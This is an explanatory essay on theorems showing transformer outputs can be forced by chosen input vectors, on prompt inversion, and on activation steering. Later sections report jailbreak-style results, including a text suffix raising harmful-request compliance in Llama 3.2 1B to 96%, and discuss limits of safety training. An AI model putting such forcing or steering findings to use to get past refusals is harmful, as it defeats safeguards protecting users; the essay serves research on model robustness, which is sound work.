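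### The argument for pre-layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, written LN, subtracts the mean from a vector's entries, rescales the result to a fixed length and applies a learned scale and shift. However long x is, LN(x) stays within a fixed distance of zero. Pre-layer normalisation applies a function f, such as attention or a two-layer network, to LN(x) and then adds the original x:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

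Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective for every continuous f:

1. LN(x) never leaves a bounded region, and f is continuous, so f(LN(x)) has some maximum length M.
2. Pick any target y. We need an x for which x + f(LN(x)) = y, or equivalently x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x).
3. F(x) is never longer than M plus the length of y. F therefore sends every point of a ball with a slightly larger radius to a point in the same ball.
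4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. At that point F(x) = x, so g(x) = y.

In one dimension, we can take 3 cos x as the bounded term, so that g(x) = x + 3 cos x, and choose the target 3. Then F(x) = 3 − 3 cos x, which always lies between 0 and 6, so F maps the interval from −7 to 7 into itself. F(x) is greater than x at x = −7 and less than x at x = 7, and because F is continuous, it must equal x somewhere in between. It does so at 0, about 0.69 and about 4.27, and g equals 3 at each. The theorem guarantees at least one such point but gives no method for finding it.

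The argument needs the added term to be both bounded and continuous. If the term were −x, which is unbounded, g would be zero everywhere. If it were 3 for positive x and −3 for negative x, g would skip all the numbers from −3 to 3.

The textbook formula for layer normalisation has a break of this kind, because it divides by zero when all the entries of x are equal. Software avoids the problem by adding a small positive constant in the denominator, which makes the function continuous. The proof covers this version, because it uses only the continuity and boundedness of LN. It also covers RMSNorm, the variant that Llama models use.

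### From one block to a GPT-style model

If two functions are surjective and the first's output space is the second's input space, applying one after the other is also surjective. A GPT block consists of attention followed by a two-layer network, each with pre-layer normalisation. To handle sequences, Jiang and Haghtalab treat n vectors of d entries as one vector of n·d entries and repeat the argument. A stack of blocks is therefore surjective, so for any n output vectors there are n input vectors that produce them.

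The inputs here are the vectors that enter the first block, and we may choose them freely, as in a soft prompt. The outputs are the vectors that leave the last block, from which the model computes its token scores. The model computes all n outputs in one pass and feeds none of them back as input.

This result needs no exception for unusual weights. A block whose weights are all zero returns its input unchanged, and Jiang and Haghtalab point out that this identity function is surjective even though it does nothing interesting. Surjectivity therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

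Trained models keep some of this behaviour. Each block changes the vector at a position by at most a fixed length, so the stack's output at any position lies within some distance C of the input there. Getting an output vector far from zero therefore requires an input vector near it. The input then already contains most of the output, like a hard prompt that quotes the text it is meant to elicit.

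Jiang and Haghtalab tested the result on GPT-2, using 200 steps of gradient descent to find each input vector in turn. They used 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after the model was trained, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. The method found inputs for all 45, taking about ten seconds per token. Each new vector had to produce only one more token, whereas Kuratov and colleagues made a single vector reproduce more than a thousand.

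They conclude that we should be cautious about inferring from a model's output that its training data contained a copyrighted text. That is right for inputs like these, which supply at least as much information as the text, but it does not count against evidence from prompts much shorter than the text.

### Feeding outputs back into the input

Jiang and Haghtalab also study two kinds of model that feed outputs back into the input, and get opposite results for them. The two kinds differ in the same way that forcing each token separately differs from eliciting a whole text with one prompt.

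A robot controller can alternate between observations and actions, with each action depending on everything so far, including a new observation. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that almost any sequence of actions from such a controller has a sequence of observations that produces it. We can choose each observation to bring about the next action, as in per-token forcing.

The other is a model that generates from a fixed input. It produces a vector b₁, adds b₁ to the end of its input and then produces b₂. This process is not surjective for any choice of weights. The last input vector at the second step is b₁, so b₂ must lie within distance C of b₁. If C is 10, for example, no fixed input of any length elicits the zero vector followed by a vector of length 11.

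This theorem doesn't rule out any text, because a language model feeds back the input vector of the chosen token instead of b₁. The model's next output also only has to rank the right token first, not equal a particular vector, and C may be large enough to allow that for every token. Learned vectors can reproduce hundreds of tokens under greedy decoding, which confirms that the limit still allows long texts.

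The same bound applies when an imposed context separates the prompt from the output. The last input vector then belongs to the last token of the context, and the final vector stays within distance C of it, whatever the prompt. The surjectivity theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues, who put their prompts before a Wikipedia passage. When one prompt must elicit a whole text, the theorem can guarantee only the first token, and only if the prompt comes directly before the output, because for every later token the last input is a token of the text itself.

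### From final vectors to tokens

The theorem implies that a soft prompt of a single vector can force that first token if the token's output vector w has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's output vector. The network can produce every final vector, including a large multiple of w. That final vector gives the token by far the highest score, so greedy decoding emits it. This supports the finding of Wang and colleagues that soft prompts can make randomly chosen tokens nearly certain.

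A token that fails this condition may still rank first in some other direction, unlike an unargmaxable token, which can't rank first even if the network can produce every vector.

Jiang and Haghtalab's model ends at the last block, but GPT-2 and Llama normalise the vector once more before scoring the tokens. This limits the final vector's length, so a token's probability can't come arbitrarily close to one. In Llama, the vector can still point in any direction unless one of the learned scale factors is zero, so the extra normalisation doesn't change which tokens can rank first.

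Hard prompts, however, produce almost none of the possible final vectors, because there are only finitely many prompts of any given length. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their proofs assume direct control over the input vectors, so the theorems don't apply directly to attacks that use typed prompts and exploit token-by-token generation. They call this limitation arguably reassuring, since a result for that setting could have meant a broader vulnerability.

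However, each token that can rank first does so throughout a region of final vectors, and a prompt can force the token by producing any vector in that region. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token prompts and at most 50,257 regions. The prompts' final vectors could reach every region or cluster in a few. Surjectivity over continuous inputs doesn't determine which happens, and it gives no upper bound on how long a hard prompt might need to be to force a token.

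### Injectivity, a different property

A function is injective if no two inputs share an output. Doubling whole numbers is injective but not surjective, because no whole number doubles to 3. The function x + 3 cos x is surjective but not injective, since three inputs give the output 3.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different hard prompts almost surely give different final vectors. For any two prompts, they treat the squared distance between the final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. They construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore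 give the two prompts different vectors with probability one. They also show that the vectors still differ with probability one after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

In a test of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two prompts produced the same final vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart in the last layer.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. With 16-bit entries, Llama 3.1 8B has at most 2⁶⁵˒⁵³⁶ possible final vectors. There are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens, a length well within the model's limit, so at least two of them must share a final vector. Such collisions may still be too rare to find. Nikolaou and colleagues found none even when they reduced the precision of the weights to 4 or 8 bits.

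Injectivity also makes it possible to recover a prompt from a model's internal vectors. The paper's program, SIPIT, tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2, taking 28 seconds each on average, while PEZ recovered none. But SIPIT needs the vectors that a prompt produced at every position. Someone looking for a forcing prompt has only the desired text, so SIPIT has no vectors to match.

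The word "invertible" in the title therefore has a restricted meaning. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a strictly invertible function is both injective and surjective, and that language models are invertible only if we restrict the inputs.

| Inputs | Outputs | Injective? | Surjective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | final vectors | almost surely, in exact arithmetic | no |
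| n free vectors | n final vectors | not necessarily | yes |
| Hard prompts | most probable next tokens | no | depends on the model |

Neither theorem answers the per-token question in the third row. A model could encode each prompt in its final vector without losing any information and still rank the same token first for every prompt.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use the same mathematics to study activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal states. They prove that a hard prompt almost surely can't produce exactly the steered states. Even if someone chooses the vector to match another prompt's state at one position, the states almost surely differ at the next.

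In tests on three small chat models, SIPIT found no matching token for the steered states, even at the first position. When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as if there had been no steering.

They overstate their result when they say that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. Their theorem concerns exact internal states, but many different states lead to the same text. They leave near matches and rounding effects to later work. Their experiments show similar behaviour without matching states. A short text suffix raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.2 1B complied with from 16.1% to 96.0%, compared with 98.0% under steering. With 32 or 64 example answers in the prompt, the model also refused less often, yet its internal states moved farther from the steered ones.

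Their practical warning has better support. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist changes to its internal states complied with 91.0% of requests under steering but with none when they used the suffix. Success with steering vectors is therefore poor evidence that a typed prompt would succeed.

### The conclusion for safety training

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training is not a sufficient defence on its own, and they contrast it with filters that check a model's output after it is generated. The theorem supports this conclusion when someone can set the input vectors directly. Because it holds for all weights, no training can remove every input that leads to a given sequence of output vectors. This argument does not extend to a chatbot that accepts only text, so the evidence against relying on safety training there has to come from successful searches over tokens.

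The theorem would also hold for a model trained only on cookery books. Jiang and Haghtalab intend this because they want to distinguish the risk that someone can elicit a given output from the risk that a model has dangerous knowledge. Someone who has to specify the output in detail doesn't learn anything from it.

They see a greater danger in robotics, where an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause harm. They also mention attacks that force only the opening of an answer, after which the model adds information the attacker didn't have. Surjectivity can at most explain the forced opening. The rest of the answer depends on what the model has learned and how it continues text.

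They also stress that an input may exist even if no one can find it with realistic amounts of computation or information. Finding one may be intractable in the worst case, but they think this offers little protection, because an attacker needs to succeed only sometimes and the many successful attacks suggest that computation is rarely the obstacle.

Safety training may, however, make such inputs harder to find. *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper on small changes to input vectors, reports that most such changes still led to a refusal and that a local search for changes that would make a model comply failed. The paper attributes this to safety training, which it says creates a broad region of refusals around ordinary inputs. But a local search examines only nearby vectors, so its failure is weak evidence about inputs farther away, where the paper places the narrow regions that known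 attacks exploit.
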